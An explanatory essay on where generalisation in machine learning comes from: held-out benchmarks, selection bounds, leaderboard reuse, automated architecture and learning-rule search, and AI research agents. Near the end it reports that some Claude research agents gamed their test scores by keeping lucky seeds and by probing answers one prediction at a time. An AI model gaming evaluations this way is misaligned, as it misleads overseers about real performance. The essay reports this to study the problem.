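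Ettinger and colleagues kept four benchmarks unused until the release so they could check that they had not merely tuned the model to their own tests. The table compares the 32-billion-parameter model with its predecessor, Olmo 2, on two skills.

| Skill | Tests used in development | Test kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 53.9 to 61.9 (+8.0) | 22.0 to 29.6 (+7.6) |
| Coding | 20.5 to 39.7 (+19.2) | 8.2 to 21.8 (+13.6) |

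Most of the improvement carried over to tests the team hadn't used to make its choices. But the team had picked those tests to match the skills it was trying to improve, so the scores are weaker evidence about other skills.

Training the 32-billion-parameter model reportedly cost about $2.75 million for 56 days on 1,024 processors. That figure excludes most of the outer loop, because the team had developed the recipe on models with at most 7 billion parameters. Developing a recipe on smaller models only works if the results carry over to larger ones. In Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, a trend fitted to four models with 275 million to 1.4 billion parameters predicted the average score of a 2.7-billion-parameter model to within 0.3 points.

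### How far selection can be trusted

Suppose a team tests 1,000 configurations on the same 10,000 held-out cases and keeps the best. The winner may owe part of its score to luck. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the measured accuracy of one configuration, *â*, differs from its true accuracy, *a*, by *ε* or more on *n* cases:

$$P\big(|\hat{a} - a| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

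With *k* configurations, the chance that at least one is off by that much is at most *k* times as large. Setting this total to 5% and solving for *ε* gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/0.05)}{2n}}$$

For *k* = 1,000 and *n* = 10,000, *ε* is 0.023. With 95% confidence, every measured accuracy is within 2.3 percentage points of the true one, and the selected configuration is at most 4.6 points worse than the best in the set.

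| Configurations compared | Margin with 10,000 cases | Margin with 164 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 points | 10.6 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 18.0 points |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 points | 23.1 points |

On a test with 10,000 cases, going from 1,000 configurations to a million adds only 0.7 points to the margin. The size of the test affects the margin much more. HumanEval, a common programming benchmark and one of Olmo 3's development tests, has only 164 problems.

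Selection can therefore find good in-distribution generalisation reliably, but only if some configuration already generalises. If 1,000 classifiers answered yes-or-no questions by coin toss, the best would score about 51.6% on 10,000 cases, but its true accuracy would still be 50%. Picking one configuration out of 1,000 also provides only about 10 bits of information, far too little to specify how to recognise a frog. So the outer loop needs an inner loop that turns some configurations into good solutions. This limits how much generalisation selection alone can explain, though researchers also use their own knowledge when they design the configurations.

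The bound assumes that the held-out cases come from the same source as future ones, so it doesn't apply when conditions change. With the coloured digits, more held-out cases from the training sources would make the wrong choice more certain.

The bound also assumes that the team fixes all its configurations before seeing any scores. In practice, people use each result to design the next trial. Even if they only learn whether each trial beat the last one, 1,000 rounds could lead to about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different configurations. The same formula then gives a margin of 19 points, which is a weak guarantee.

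### Reusing the same benchmark for years

Image researchers tested their models on the same few benchmarks for years, so this worst case was a real concern. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked for it in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by collecting new test images, following the original methods as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point of accuracy gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new test.

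The newer models lost the least, even though they came after more rounds of selection. If selection had caused the drop, we would expect them to have lost the most. Engstrom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that a statistical bias in how the new images were matched to the old ones explained all but about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop on ImageNet.

Roelofs and colleagues (2019) looked at more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants can repeatedly check their scores on one part of the test data while the organisers keep another part for the final ranking. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Choosing models by their scores on a shared test set seems to cause much less overfitting in practice than it could in the worst case.

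Language-model leaderboards have given more cause for concern. On Chatbot Arena, users vote between answers from two anonymous models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues reported that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score, and that Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high. Testing the chosen version again on new votes would correct this error. It would not correct for voters' tastes, however, so a company that selects for votes may still get a model with a pleasing style that is no better at anything else.

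### Choosing the problem

Researchers also decide what a system has to learn. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games without knowing the rules in advance. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. Patel passed on the philosopher Toby Ord's question about whether this meant reinforcement learning could only learn one thing at a time. Sutton didn't think so, saying, "It was not their ambition to have one agent across those games."

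The history supports him. By 2018, Hessel and colleagues at DeepMind had trained one network on all 57 Atari games, with a median score above human level. Their method, PopArt, rescales rewards so that games with large scores do not dominate training. In 2022, Lee and colleagues trained a single Transformer on recordings of play, and it played up to 46 Atari games at close to human level.

When each game is trained separately, researchers also can't observe some kinds of generalisation. A network trained only on chess can't forget Go or use anything learned from it, so MuZero's chess results are not evidence of either good or bad transfer between games.

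They are evidence about transfer between states, the kind Sutton had in mind. After the opening, most positions in a chess game were not in the network's training data, and MuZero's search relies on the network's evaluations of them. If those evaluations were good only for positions from training, MuZero would lose. This counts against Sutton's remark in the same exchange that "We're not seeing transfer anywhere", at least for new positions within one game.

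### Whether this conflicts with the Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built their own knowledge into their systems, only to be outperformed by search and learning on faster computers. He also credits human choices with the generalisation in current models. The two claims are compatible if those choices help now and automated methods will eventually do better. Sutton told Patel that language models use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and he expects systems that learn from experience to supersede them.

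The essay's argument applies to some of the choices behind Olmo 3 better than to others. Generating 750,000 problems in the style of a benchmark builds in human knowledge about a particular subject. Residual connections contain no facts about mathematics or chess, and they help on many kinds of data. People supplied both, but residual connections look more like the general methods the essay recommends.

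Sutton doesn't treat the essay as a law, either. When Patel asked whether it would still hold once AI systems could do research, he called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history". The essay suggests that automated search should overtake hand-tuning in the outer loop as computing gets cheaper.

### Automating data and architecture

Automated data mixing is already practical, but Ai2's *Olmix* (2026) says that many developers still resort to "manual tweaking of the mix". Its method reuses earlier search results when the data change. In one sequence of changes, *Olmix* reports 64 small training runs for the first search, eight after one source was revised and none after another was removed.

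Automated architecture search has a longer record. In 2018, Zoph and colleagues used reinforcement learning to design a small building block for image networks on CIFAR-10, then stacked copies of it into a larger network for ImageNet, a larger dataset. That network was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the best human design of the time and needed less computation. But people had decided which operations the block could contain and how the copies fitted together. Li and Talwalkar showed in 2019 that random search within such human-designed spaces could compete with much more elaborate search methods, so a good part of the credit belonged to the people who designed the spaces.

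People still find large improvements by hand. Olmo Hybrid replaces many of Olmo 3's attention layers with recurrent ones, which carry a running summary of the text forward. According to Ai2 (2026), it matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. Its advantage looks much smaller in the final scores. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports 55.1 against 54.6 in maths and 32.4 against 30.9 in coding after both models trained on 6 trillion tokens.

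### A learning rule found by machine

Automated search can also change the learning algorithm itself. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) searched for an update rule using only toy environments, and found one that learned to play Atari games reasonably well. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) scaled up the idea.

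In their method, a second network with weights *η* provides the targets that an agent learns from. The agent, with weights *θ*, takes a step towards those targets, and the outer loop then adjusts *η* so that the agent earns more reward *J* after learning:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_\eta(\theta), \qquad \eta \leftarrow \eta + \beta \nabla_\eta J(\theta')$$

MAML uses a similar double loop to find good starting weights, but here the loop learns the rule for changing those weights. Many agents train with the rule in many games, so it has to work for all of them. The designers did not specify what some of the agent's predictions should mean, and the rule came to use them to predict large rewards and how varied the agent's future actions would be.

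The discovered rule beat the best hand-designed ones on Atari, but the search had used the same games, so that result alone doesn't test transfer. The rule also did well on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, which the search had not used. A second version, discovered on 103 environments instead of 57, did even better. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), the search on the 57 Atari games took about 34.2 billion steps of play.

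This is the best counterexample so far to the idea that good generalisation requires human involvement. It also complicates the claim about gradient descent, since both loops used it. People still chose the environments, all of which were single-player games. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) explains that in cooperative games, an agent's learning also changes what its partner experiences, and the partner's learning then changes what the agent experiences.

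### AI agents that do the research

Language models can now run the whole outer loop by writing code, doing the "fiddling" that Sutton attributed to people. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, in which an agent edits a training script, tests the result and keeps or discards the change.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. They scored each method by the share of the gap it recovered:

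$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model's score} - \text{weak model's score}}{\text{score with correct labels} - \text{weak model's score}}$$

If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a dataset about which chat answers people prefer. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

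Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on new datasets, retuning the settings but not changing the methods. The best method worked on both maths and code. The other worked on maths, but Anthropic reports that it worsened results on code. On a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, one of the top methods gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The agents could check their test scores as often as they liked, which led to the problem that Hoeffding's bound describes. Some tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. Others worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen these tricks and recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

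In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Each agent saw scores on three to five benchmarks but did not know that the researchers had held back another. For all ten behaviours, the top-ranked method also improved on the original model's score on the hidden benchmark. The improvements held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the results did not generalise, so generalisation depended on the researchers' choice to use several different benchmarks.

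The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. In separate runs, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. But the agents still drew on human research. Anthropic reports that they mostly refined methods already favoured in the research literature, and that 98% of their proposals for making models less likely to agree with mistaken users relied on one published technique.

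The two projects give mixed evidence on how much guidance is useful. Wen and colleagues found that a fixed sequence of research steps made their agents perform worse, much as *The Bitter Lesson* would predict. But giving each agent a different broad direction at the start made the agents faster and raised their final score, because otherwise they converged on the same few ideas.

In these experiments, people still chose the problem and the tests. An agent could take over more of the outer loop if working on one research problem made it better at the next, but *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* notes that most studies have measured progress only within a single problem.
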